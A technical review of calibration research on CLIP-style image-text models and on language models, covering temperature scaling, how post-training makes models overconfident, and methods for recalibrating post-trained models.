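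The ImageNet classifiers included Swin, BEiT, DeiT and ConvNeXt models, which other studies have found to be underconfident on clean images. Recalibrating such models can worsen their calibration under a strong shift, which may explain why scaling had opposite effects on the two groups. Many of the image-text models were overconfident before scaling, and lowering their confidence helps on both ordinary and shifted images. OpenAI's models had little overconfidence, which fits the small change in their ECE.

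These test sets may also be a smaller shift for image-text models. An ImageNet classifier learns mostly from photographs, whereas image-text pairs from the web also include drawings and paintings. CLIP's temperature is also already fitted on ImageNet, which differs from the data CLIP was trained on.

Temperature scaling does not make every image-text model well calibrated. In the 84-model study's comparison of training methods, ViTamin-L was the most accurate of eight models (0.79), but scaling reduced its ECE only from 0.21 to 0.17. Scaling reduced the ECE of SigLIP with a ViT-L/16 encoder from 0.07 to 0.04, which is close to CLIP's.

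### How far the temperature carries over

In the 35-model study, Tu and colleagues tested whether temperature scaling would fail when the temperatures were fitted on unsuitable data. Temperatures fitted on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, or on the photographs in DomainNet, which has 345, still substantially lowered ECE on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. After this recalibration, the models' average confidence also explained more of the variation in accuracy between them, with the share rising from about 0.6 to above 0.9.

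The level of detail in the calibration labels mattered little. Tu and colleagues fitted temperatures on broad categories such as "bag" and tested on narrow ones such as "backpack", then did the reverse. Calibrating in either direction lowered ECE considerably, although matching the level of detail worked slightly better. Visual similarity between the calibration and test images was only weakly related to the remaining error, but combining it with similarity between the label sets predicted calibration better. Calibration data that resemble the task are therefore still preferable.

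The choice of prompt had little effect on calibration. A temperature fitted with one simple prompt also worked for other handwritten prompts and for descriptions generated by a language model. Similarly, in the 84-model study, OpenAI's ViT-B/16 model had an ECE between 0.05 and 0.07 before scaling for seven sets of prompts, and 0.06 for all of them after scaling. Language-model prompts often improved accuracy but did not clearly improve calibration.

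When fitting the temperature, ECE stopped improving after 40 to 50 randomly chosen images, even on ImageNet, where a sample that small has no images of most of the 1,000 classes. So few images are enough because the fit determines only one number for all classes. This result is an average over ten random samples, so a single sample of 50 images can be less representative. If a model's accuracy is 65%, the accuracy measured on 50 images has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. A few hundred images are safer if they are easy to obtain.

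The other post-hoc methods performed as their number of parameters would suggest. Splines and histogram binning worked with about 100 images, while vector scaling needed about 5,000. Splines also transferred to other label sets. The versions of histogram binning and vector scaling that Tu and colleagues used can't do this because they fit separate parameters for each class.

### Calibration without labelled images

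Since the calibration images need not resemble the task closely, Tu and colleagues tried generating them. They asked GPT-3 to describe each class and passed the descriptions to Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Each image came with a label because the class was known in advance. One image per narrow class was enough to improve calibration on the sketches:

| Set of classes | ECE before / after | Average difference between mean confidence and accuracy, before / after |
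|---|---|---|
| Entity13 | 0.15 / 0.05 | 0.152 / 0.051 |
| Entity30 | 0.16 / 0.04 | 0.161 / 0.036 |
| Living17 | 0.22 / 0.12 | 0.219 / 0.115 |
| Nonliving26 | 0.13 / 0.05 | 0.127 / 0.053 |

The last column gives the absolute difference. It nearly equals ECE in every row, and a single temperature corrects this pattern best. One generated image for each narrow class worked better than five for each broad category.

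The approach also worked on the satellite images in EuroSAT, where calibration improved with temperatures fitted on ImageNet and with temperatures fitted on 68 generated pictures of living things. By contrast, temperature scaling hardly changed the average ECE of the frozen satellite encoders that Lehmann and colleagues tested under cloud. The two results are compatible, because EuroSAT's images are clear and the encoders' problem arose when the images became degraded.

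Li and colleagues proposed setting the temperature from unlabelled test images. They run a task-specific classifier on the same images and choose the temperature that brings CLIP's probabilities closest to the classifier's. This lowered CLIP's ECE, compared with using raw similarities, from 0.384 to 0.061 on Tiny-ImageNet and from 0.116 to 0.018 on a set of satellite images. However, the classifier may be overconfident under distribution shift, and CLIP's probabilities would then be overconfident too. Li and colleagues designed the method to estimate the classifier's accuracy, and for that purpose it matters more that the two models' confidences are comparable than that they are calibrated. For calibration alone, CLIP's standard scale is a simpler starting point and was sometimes better.

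### Prompt tuning, adapters and fine-tuning

Users who have some labelled images often adapt CLIP to their task. This may make it overconfident, because CLIP's large logit scale magnifies small changes in similarity. If training widens the difference between an image's similarities to two class names from 0.02 to 0.04, the confidence in a two-class task rises from 0.88 to 0.98. Repeated training on a few images may also widen the difference on misclassified test images.

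The evidence for this argument is mixed. In their 84-model study, Tu and colleagues applied several methods to OpenAI's CLIP models and tested them on ImageNet and its variants.

| Method | What it does | Effect on calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CoOp | Learns vectors that replace the words of the prompt | Stays well calibrated |
| PromptSRC | Learns prompts while limiting departures from the original CLIP | Stays well calibrated |
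| Tip-Adapter | Adds information from stored features of labelled images | Stays well calibrated |
| LP-FT | Trains a linear classifier first, then the whole network | Slightly worse, but recovers after temperature scaling |
| WiSE-FT | Averages the weights of the original and the fine-tuned model | Slightly worse, but recovers after temperature scaling |
| FLYP | Continues CLIP's contrastive training on the labelled images | Overconfident, even after temperature scaling |

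The three methods that leave most of CLIP unchanged also preserved its calibration. FLYP keeps CLIP's original training objective but still had the worst calibration of the six methods. It did improve accuracy, so a user who chose a method by accuracy alone could end up with the least reliable confidence scores.

The same study found that ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet raised accuracy but also raised calibration error on every test set. An earlier version, *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024), instead states that fine-tuning lowered calibration error. That is probably a slip, because the sentence appears under a heading that describes a trade-off between calibration and classification. In both versions, zero-shot models are better calibrated than fine-tuned ones after temperature scaling. Linear probes on CLIP features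 were also slightly overconfident, but their confidence comes from a newly trained classifier, not from CLIP's scale.

These tests use the same classes for adaptation and evaluation, but people also tune a prompt on some classes, called base classes, and then use it to recognise new ones. A temperature fitted on the base classes may be wrong for the new classes, because tuning can change the similarities for the two groups by different amounts.

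*Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP* (2024) addresses this problem with Distance-Aware Calibration, which adjusts the temperature for each prediction according to how far the predicted class name is from the base classes in the text encoder's space. Names close to the base classes can keep a temperature similar to the fitted one, while distant names get a different one. In the paper's experiments, the method improved calibration on new classes after prompt tuning and maintained performance on the base classes. It can also be combined with other scaling methods and does not slow the model down.

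After any adaptation, users should therefore measure the signed gap again instead of reusing the zero-shot model's temperature. If they plan to add class names later, they should measure the gap separately on classes left out of training. A model can be well calibrated on the classes it was tuned on but overconfident on others, and an average over both would partly hide the difference.

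## Are language models calibrated, and what does post-training change?

The probabilities that base language models assign to their answers are usually well calibrated when the models answer without first writing out their reasoning. Post-training tends to make these probabilities overconfident, and training on preferences or rewards seems to harm calibration more than training on example answers does. The confidence a model states in words is often unreliable even before post-training.

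### Kinds of confidence in a language model

An image classifier has one obvious measure of confidence, but researchers must choose among several for a language model. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that the same model can be well calibrated by one measure and poorly calibrated by another.

Token probability is the most direct measure, and for a multiple-choice question the probability of the answer's letter is enough. For free text, multiplying the probabilities of all $T$ tokens gives the probability of the whole answer $y$ to a question $x$:

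$$p(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x)\; p(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\,\cdots\, p(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

The probability a language model assigns to a sequence of tokens is for one exact wording. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France gives 0.4 to "Paris", 0.3 to "It's Paris" and 0.2 to "The capital is Paris". Together, these wordings give the same answer a probability of 0.9, but none has a probability above 0.4. Long answers have tiny probabilities for the same reason, so researchers often take the $T$-th root, where $T$ is the number of tokens, to get an average probability per token. That average measures how predictable the wording is, not how likely the answer is to be right.

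Semantic confidence is the total probability of all wordings with the same meaning, which is 0.9 in this example. Researchers estimate it by asking the same question many times and counting how often the most common answer appears.

Stated confidence is what the model writes, such as "80%", when someone asks how sure it is. This is the only kind of confidence most users see. In a method called P(True), the researcher shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is true, and reads the probability of the token for "true".

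### From fine-tuned BERT to GPT-4

Early studies used language models as classifiers. In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) compared two fine-tuned pretrained models, BERT and RoBERTa, with DA and ESIM, two smaller networks in which only the word vectors were pretrained. The three tasks were to decide whether one sentence follows from another, whether two questions mean the same thing, and which of four continuations of a text is most plausible. The table gives ECE on in-distribution test data, then on a different dataset for the same kind of task.

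| Model | Parameters (millions) | Entailment | Paraphrase | Continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 0.4 | 0.010 / 0.088 | 0.034 / 0.098 | 0.060 / 0.404 |
| ESIM | 4 | 0.013 / 0.128 | 0.037 / 0.084 | 0.070 / 0.196 |
| BERT | 110 | 0.025 / 0.070 | 0.027 / 0.085 | 0.025 / 0.126 |
| RoBERTa | 110 | 0.019 / 0.036 | 0.023 / 0.096 | 0.018 / 0.119 |

On in-distribution data, the pretrained models were better calibrated on two of the three tasks, and the small networks were better on entailment. Under distribution shift, pretraining helped with entailment and continuation but made no clear difference for paraphrases. Part of the advantage may come from higher accuracy. On the continuation task, for example, RoBERTa was right 82% of the time and DA only 47%. The best in-distribution temperatures for BERT and RoBERTa were between 0.99 and 1.39, so fine-tuning left them at most moderately overconfident.

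In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested four base (not fine-tuned) models from the AI company Anthropic, with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, the largest models assigned well-calibrated probabilities to the answer letters. Calibration improved with model size and with a few worked examples in the prompt.

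Good calibration required showing the model all the options before it answered. Replacing one of them with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely. When the models judged their own answers without examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically near 0.5, but it became reasonably well calibrated with 20 examples.

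Kadavath and colleagues also briefly tested models after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. These models looked very miscalibrated, but a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected their calibration on three evaluations. In a choice between two answers, that temperature lowers a confidence of 0.99 to 0.86.

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) found that the model's calibration was worse after post-training, according to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense. Even so, *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found GPT-4 much better calibrated than GPT-3.5 on questions for the US medical licensing exam. Of the answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96, 93% were right, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5 at a similar probability.

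### Semantic calibration

Multiple-choice results don't reveal whether a model is calibrated when it answers in its own words. Nakkiran and colleagues, in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, address this with a definition based on meaning. A function $B$ assigns every possible answer $z$ to a class, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong together. The probability of class $k$ is the total probability of its wordings:

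$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z:\,B(x,z)=k} p(z \mid x)$$

The model's semantic answer is the class with the largest probability, and its semantic confidence $c$ is that probability. The model is semantically calibrated if, for every $c$, a fraction $c$ of the answers with confidence $c$ are correct. This definition treats the language model as an ordinary classifier, although it may have a very large number of classes.

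Nakkiran and colleagues estimated these quantities by sampling 50 answers to each question at temperature 1. For most mathematics answers, a program extracted the final result and compared it with the others. For trivia and for full sentences, a second language model extracted a short answer, and it grouped equivalent trivia answers. Errors by the second model could affect the result. The estimates are also somewhat noisy with only 50 samples. If the true semantic confidence is 0.7, the standard error is about 0.06.

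### Why pretraining could produce semantic calibration

Language models are pretrained to predict tokens, and the training objective has no explicit term for the meaning of an answer. Nakkiran and colleagues explain why a model's confidence in the meaning of its answers could still be calibrated. If that confidence were systematically wrong, a simple adjustment would lower the model's loss, and pretraining should already have made that adjustment.

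Take all the questions on which a model has a semantic confidence of 0.7, and suppose it is right on only 60% of them. One could multiply the probability of every wording of its top answer by the same factor $e^{\tau}$ and then rescale all probabilities to add up to 1. If $c$ is the confidence and $a$ the accuracy, the average loss changes by

$$\Delta(\tau) = \log\bigl(1 - c + c\,e^{\tau}\bigr) - a\tau$$

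The slope of this function at $\tau = 0$ is $c - a$. In the example the slope is positive, so a negative $\tau$ lowers the loss. The best value is about −0.44, which lowers the confidence to 0.6 and reduces the loss by 0.023 per question. When $c$ equals $a$, the slope is zero, and because the function is convex, no other $\tau$ gives a lower loss.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove more generally that a model is semantically calibrated if and only if no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss, a condition they call local loss optimality. This requirement is modest because a model can give many wrong answers and still be impossible to improve by changing its confidence alone.

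Nakkiran and colleagues then assume that pretraining leaves a base model close to locally loss-optimal, meaning that no adjustment it could easily learn would lower its loss by much. An earlier theorem supports a weaker claim, that if small networks can represent a set of adjustments, those adjustments would do little to improve the best network in a somewhat larger family. No proof covers language models as developers actually train them.

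It remains to ask when the adjustment is easy to learn. The difficulty is that a language model writes one token at a time, so it has to start changing probabilities before the answer exists. Let $g_i$ be the probability that an answer will end up in the top class, given its first $i$ tokens. The adjusted probability of the next token is then proportional to

$$p(z_i \mid x, z_{<i})\,\bigl[1 + (e^{\tau} - 1)\,g_i\bigr]$$

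The right $\tau$ depends on $g_0$, the model's semantic confidence before the first token. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can compute the adjustment from the original token probabilities and the values of $g$. A model with access to those values could therefore represent the adjustment compactly, but they do not prove that training would lead it to do so.

The full argument therefore implies that a model should be calibrated if it learned by minimising log loss on data like the test questions and can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, even if it can't predict the correct answer. The argument gives no reason to expect larger models to be better calibrated than smaller ones.

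### Direct answers and chain of thought

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 experiments on Qwen, Mistral, Llama and Gemma models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters (the paper's text says "Gemini", but its model list says "Gemma"). The questions came from two mathematics datasets (GSM8K, at school level, and OpenMathInstruct-2, mostly at competition level) and two factual datasets (TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA). Every prompt included five worked examples, which showed the model whether to answer in a few words, in a full sentence or, for mathematics only, after writing out its reasoning steps (a chain of thought).

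Nearly all base models, even those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a few words or a sentence. Their calibration error did not correlate with accuracy. On multiple-choice questions, however, larger models were better calibrated. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

Chain of thought also harmed calibration in base models, but it made them underconfident, probably because the semantic answer is a majority vote. If a model reaches the right number 70% of the time and its mistakes are spread over many different numbers, the most common answer is almost always right, but its confidence is only 0.7. That confidence would be about right for a single sampled answer, so the underconfidence applies only to the vote. Post-trained models with chain of thought were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on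 the harder mathematics problems.

Nakkiran and colleagues predicted that chain of thought could break calibration because the model usually can't predict its final answer before working through the problem. To test this explanation, they trained small add-on modules for five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of the model's own answers from a GSM8K question alone. The models were well calibrated where the modules predicted well, and most of the failures in both prediction and calibration involved chain of thought. However, the comparison has only 15 points from one model family and one dataset, and hard reasoning could worsen prediction and calibration for separate reasons.

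The theory also does not cover questions unlike the pretraining data. For example, Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised to see miscalibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Kadavath and colleagues had found large base models well calibrated on TruthfulQA, but in a multiple-choice format that included the true answer among the options shown.

### Instruction tuning and preference training

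Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers using the same log loss as pretraining. Preference training and reinforcement learning use other objectives, and this difference matters for calibration.

Suppose the best available evidence gives one answer a 60% chance of being right and another a 40% chance. A model minimises its expected log loss by giving them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If it instead receives a reward of 1 for each right answer, sampling in those proportions gets an average reward of 0.52, while always giving the first answer gets 0.6. The reward therefore favours a model that always gives the first answer, with a semantic confidence of 1 and an accuracy of 60%.

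Nakkiran and colleagues compared a base Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a version with supervised fine-tuning and a version with both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO uses pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also found DPO the worst calibrated of the methods it compared. Supervised fine-tuning can also harm calibration, because several passes over a small dataset can cause the overfitting described earlier for image classifiers.

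Researchers have also proposed more specific causes, and Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) summarise two of them in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. Leng and colleagues (2025) found that the reward models used in RLHF, which score answers in place of people, often favour confident-sounding answers whether or not they are right. The other cause, proposed in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, is "preference collapse", in which a model concentrates on the preferred answer and neglects others that could be correct.

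Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also measured how much post-training harms calibration in recent open models, by comparing base and instruction-tuned versions of six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They ran the tuned versions both with a plain prompt and with the chat template, which marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. The table gives accuracy and ECE, computed from the probabilities of the answer letters.

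| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 62.8% / 0.066 | 68.8% / 0.118 | 69.1% / 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74.0% / 0.057 | 78.6% / 0.080 | 79.3% / 0.109 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 67.7% / 0.043 | 69.8% / 0.240 | 73.0% / 0.242 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81.4% / 0.040 | 82.1% / 0.113 | 83.2% / 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49.5% / 0.062 | 57.0% / 0.384 | 58.1% / 0.421 |
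| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73.0% / 0.103 | 74.4% / 0.223 | 74.5% / 0.245 |

Average ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.19 with tuning and to 0.22 with the chat template, so tuning caused most of the increase. In each family, the larger tuned model had the lower ECE. The small Gemma model was wrong on 42% of the questions and had an ECE of 0.42, which means it assigned almost 100% confidence to nearly every answer.

The test set seems to have had only about 285 questions, since 15 of the 18 reported accuracies are whole multiples of 1/285. With that many questions, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of roughly 0.05 by chance, so the differences among the base models mean little. Most of the increases in ECE after tuning are too large to be due to chance.

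### Stated confidence and a model's "own" answers

Asking the models for their confidence did not avoid the problem. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed each model a question's four options one at a time and asked how likely each option was to be correct. The averages below are over the six models.

| Measure of confidence | ECE, base | ECE, tuned with chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer letter | 0.06 | 0.22 |
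| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Stated in words, from "very low" to "very high" | 0.34 | 0.50 |

The first row comes from the ordinary multiple-choice test, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. For the stated-confidence figures, three of every four options shown to the model were wrong, so a model that answered "90%" each time would have an ECE of 0.65. This makes the figures look worse than they would for answers the model chose itself. They still show that the models, including the base models, failed to lower their stated confidence for wrong options.

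In the same experiment, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that a model's confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. They placed the same answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's turn. Confidence was higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn, by 0.16 when measured with P(True), 0.18 with percentages and 0.27 with words. The effect also appeared on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and a version of MMLU without answer options.

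Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias. Sycophancy, the tendency of post-trained models to agree with users, should have had the opposite effect and raised confidence in the user's answers. Part of the effect might come from the wording of the two prompts for stated percentages, since one asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer". On MMLU, most of the answers in the assistant's turn were options that the model would not have picked, so the bias depends on whose turn the answer appears in, not on how the answer was produced.

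### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Developers train many recent models to reason by giving them mathematics or programming problems and rewarding answers that a program verifies as correct. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The reward does not depend on how confident the model was.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that every model they examined had an ECE above 0.3 even before this training. They use "base models" to mean models to which they had not yet applied their own reinforcement learning. The models in their tables are Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3 models in "non-thinking" mode, which developers had already post-trained. The result therefore does not contradict the finding that base models are well calibrated before any post-training.

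The test problems were also hard. The result above 0.3 comes from the AMC, a US mathematics competition. Ma and colleagues give fuller results for Qwen3-8B on several benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Before GRPO: error rate / ECE | After GRPO: error rate / ECE |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 15.3% / 0.075 | 9.6% / 0.054 |
| AMC 2023 | 36.8% / 0.204 | 23.9% / 0.160 |
| AMC 2024 | 50.6% / 0.329 | 36.1% / 0.264 |
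| AIME 2024 | 72.5% / 0.461 | 57.5% / 0.370 |
| AIME 2025 | 80.0% / 0.486 | 70.8% / 0.469 |

ECE rises with the error rate, as it must if a model stays highly confident even on hard problems. On MATH-500, the easiest benchmark, the same model's ECE was only 0.075.

The two studies also measure confidence differently. Ma and colleagues define it as the product of all token probabilities in the response, but they report an average of about 0.88 early in training. If every token in a 500-token solution had a probability of 0.88, the product would be about $10^{-28}$, so the reported figures are probably averages per token. Such an average can be high for a fluent solution that contains a mistake. Nakkiran and colleagues instead measured how often a base model's direct answers agreed in meaning. The two sets of results are compatible because the studies tested different models, ways of answering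 and kinds of confidence.

The table also gives mixed evidence on whether reinforcement learning worsens calibration. After GRPO, average ECE across the five benchmarks fell from 0.311 to 0.248 because the model solved more problems. But its average confidence on AIME 2024 rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training. Ma and colleagues therefore also report a calibration error for overconfident bins alone, which rose from 0.312 to 0.362. By their definition, this error is part of ECE and can't exceed it, but the reported values do, so they are probably averages over only the predictions in those bins. If so, the model's overconfident answers became more overconfident even though overall ECE fell.

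Ma and colleagues' theoretical explanation resembles the reward example above. If a model is rewarded only for a correct final answer, it can earn the maximum reward by putting all its probability on one correct solution. They state that every optimal model does this, but their detailed proof shows that spreading probability over several correct solutions scores just as well, so the reward doesn't require collapse onto one solution.

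Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, found a different kind of harm. They measured the probability that a correct answer has higher confidence than an incorrect answer to the same question (AUC), again basing confidence on the average probability per token. During GRPO training of Qwen2.5-Math models, accuracy rose steadily while AUC fell. Rescaling confidence without changing the order of the answers can't repair this, because more wrong answers now rank above correct ones.

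Wang and colleagues trace the decline to how GRPO compares answers. Its updates increase the sum of the confidence differences between right and wrong answers, so a large difference in one pair can make up for a wrong order in another. For example, a model with differences of +5 and −1 has a larger sum than a model with +1 and +1, although the first ranks only one of the two pairs correctly and the second ranks both correctly. Wang and colleagues prove that maximising this sum does not guarantee the best AUC, which explains why AUC can fall but does not prove that it must.

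### Long texts and entropy calibration

Calibrated probabilities for short answers do not ensure good behaviour over a long text. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, study a separate form of calibration, which compares a model's uncertainty while writing with its loss on human text. A model $\hat p$ is entropy calibrated if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat Y \sim \hat p}\bigl[-\log \hat p(\hat Y)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim p^*}\bigl[-\log \hat p(Y)\bigr]$$

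where $p^*$ is the distribution of human text. The left side is the model's entropy, the average surprise of its own writing measured by its own probabilities. The right side is its log loss on human writing. If entropy is too high, the model is underconfident and its text becomes incoherent. If it is too low, the text becomes repetitive.

When a base model generates text, its entropy per token starts out about right but then rises. In pretraining, the model predicts each token from earlier human text. In generation, it continues from its own output, so one odd token makes the next ones harder to predict and errors build up.

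Cao and colleagues used a simple model to estimate whether more training data would solve this. They assume that a text derails once it includes a token that appeared only once in training. In language, the frequency of the $i$-th most common word is roughly proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$. With $m$ training tokens, the probability of generating such a rare token is then proportional to

$$m^{\,1/\alpha - 1}$$

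Ordinary prose has an $\alpha$ close to 1, which puts the exponent close to zero because more data always brings in new rare words. Cao and colleagues measured an $\alpha$ of 1.5 for computer code, which gives an exponent of −0.33 and faster improvement.

They tested these predictions on four families of base models, ranging from 410 million to 72 billion parameters, by having them continue Wikipedia articles, short stories and programming solutions. Calibration error fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of about −0.05 for the two kinds of prose and −0.3 for code. Halving the error would therefore take a model about ten times larger for code and a million times larger for prose. Error fell faster with size in newer families than in older ones, with exponents of about −0.13 for prose, possibly because their training data differed. Three datasets are too few to firmly establish the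 link with word frequencies.

Base language models are too uncertain over long texts. Instruction tuning lowers their entropy, which is part of why post-trained models can write long, coherent texts, but it also raises their log loss on human text. In the largest models, it now lowers entropy too far, which makes them too certain. Post-training also makes models more certain in their short answers.

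### Evidence on recent commercial models

Developers publish little about the calibration of their newest models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. All nine included results on dozens of capability and safety benchmarks, but none included calibration, which OpenAI had reported for GPT-4.

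Independent researchers can test a model's stated confidence without the developer's help, but they can see token probabilities only if the developer provides them. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran their ownership test on GPT-5.2 and found the same bias. On MMLU, the model was more confident in answers that appeared in the assistant's turn, by 0.08 with P(True), 0.11 with percentages and 0.22 with words. Its ECE was also 0.08 to 0.11 higher for those answers. They report only these differences, so readers cannot tell from this test how well calibrated GPT-5.2 is overall.

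## How can a post-trained language model be recalibrated?

Temperature scaling removes most of a post-trained language model's overconfidence on multiple-choice answers if labelled questions of the same kind are available to fit the temperature. The fitted temperature often fails on other kinds of text, so the method is less useful for a general-purpose assistant than for a classifier. Researchers have also tried predicting the temperature from the questions, inferring it from the base model, prompting the model for a confidence estimate, and retraining the model.

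### Why the recipe for classifiers does not carry over

An image classifier performs one task with a fixed list of classes. *Thermometer* (Shen, Das and colleagues, 2024) points out that people use one language model for many tasks, often without labelled data for any of them, and that a free-text answer has no obvious class probability to adjust. Some developers also hide the token probabilities, so users cannot rescale the logits.

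For free-text answers, one can rescale P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being right. Because there are only two classes, right and wrong, Platt scaling is a better choice than temperature scaling if this probability is consistently too high.

The best temperature also depends on the text. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) fitted two temperatures for each of four post-trained models, one on multiple-choice exam questions and the other on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and written responses. They tested both temperatures on exam questions.

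| Model | ECE, uncalibrated | $T$ from exam questions: value / ECE | $T$ from Alpaca: value / ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu (8B) | 0.178 | 2.18 / 0.022 | 0.53 / 0.251 |
| Vicuna (7B) | 0.058 | 1.42 / 0.029 | 0.85 / 0.095 |
| OLMo 2 (7B) | 0.112 | 1.98 / 0.059 | 1.48 / 0.061 |
| Mistral (7B) | 0.335 | 6.44 / 0.056 | 2.00 / 0.274 |

The temperature fitted on exam questions worked well for all four models. The one fitted on Alpaca made Llama and Vicuna more overconfident, because it was below 1 when they needed a value above 1. CLIP's temperature carries over much better, but CLIP always matches images with class names, whereas exam questions and written responses are different kinds of prediction. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) note in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* that few of the tokens in ordinary text contain answers or facts. A temperature fitted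 to all tokens therefore mostly reflects how well the model predicts wording.

### A predicted temperature for each task

Thermometer, the method of Shen and colleagues, estimates a task's temperature from its questions alone. A small network $\psi$ reads the language model's internal representation $\phi(x_n)$ of each question and outputs a number. The average over all $N$ questions is the temperature for the task:

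$$T = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\psi\bigl(\phi(x_n)\bigr)$$

Training the small network requires labelled questions from other tasks. At each step, the procedure picks one of these tasks, computes $T$ for a batch of its questions, and adjusts the network to lower the NLL at that temperature. The language model does not change, and it runs only about 0.5% slower.

Shen and colleagues tested this on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat. On MMLU, they trained on 56 of the 57 subjects and tested on the remaining one, repeating the process until every subject had been the test subject. For free-text answers, they used P(True) on six datasets from the MRQA collection.

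| Source of the confidence | Average ECE, MMLU | Average ECE, free text |
|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated probabilities | 0.260 | 0.127 |
| One temperature fitted on other tasks | 0.119 | 0.071 |
| Thermometer | 0.078 | 0.065 |
| Temperature fitted on the tested task's own labels | 0.062 | 0.029 |

Thermometer improved calibration on all 57 MMLU subjects, but a single temperature shared across tasks achieved most of that improvement. Thermometer was barely better than the shared temperature on free text, and the two were about equal for this model on BIG-bench, a more varied benchmark. The average ECEs on MMLU may be close to the lowest measurable with this test, because chance inflates ECE when a subject has only a few hundred questions.

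Thermometer, which used no labelled questions from the subject being tested, did better than ordinary temperature scaling with fewer than about 30 labelled questions per subject. Thermometer improved sharply when the number of training tasks rose from five to ten, and more slowly after that. Temperatures predicted with the 7-billion-parameter model also improved the calibration of the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions, so a developer doesn't need to train a separate predictor for each size.

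### A predicted temperature for each token

Adaptive Temperature Scaling, from Xie and colleagues, predicts a temperature for every token. It adds one transformer layer that takes the model's last hidden state as input and outputs a factor that multiplies all logits at that position.

The layer learns from Alpaca-style text with an unusual loss. Where the model's top token is right, the loss is the usual NLL with weight $1-w$. Where it is wrong, the loss has weight $w$ and its target is an equal probability for every token in the vocabulary. If the top token is right with probability $a$ and the layer could set probabilities freely, the loss would be lowest at a confidence of almost exactly

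$$\frac{(1-w)\,a}{(1-w)\,a + w\,(1-a)}$$

With $w = 0.5$, the confidence equals $a$, so the loss rewards calibration of the top token. For $a = 0.6$, a weight of 0.1 would give a confidence of 0.93, and a weight of 0.6 would give 0.50. Xie and colleagues mostly used 0.5 and did not try values above 0.6 because the model was becoming underconfident.

The table gives ECE for the uncalibrated model, then with one temperature, then with a temperature per token.

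| Model | MMLU | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat (7B) | 0.298 / 0.270 / 0.125 | 0.221 / 0.187 / 0.069 | 0.507 / 0.492 / 0.197 |
| Llama-2-Chat (13B) | 0.228 / 0.175 / 0.092 | 0.150 / 0.065 / 0.061 | 0.484 / 0.443 / 0.192 |
| Qwen-Chat (7B) | 0.141 / 0.093 / 0.050 | 0.272 / 0.269 / 0.254 | 0.372 / 0.313 / 0.165 |

None of the three benchmarks resembles the training text, so the method transfers much better than a single temperature fitted on similar text. It's less clear that separate temperatures are the reason. When Xie and colleagues trained the same layer with ordinary NLL, the smaller Llama's ECE on MMLU was 0.226, not far below the 0.270 of a single temperature. The rest of the improvement came from the special loss, which they did not try with a single temperature.

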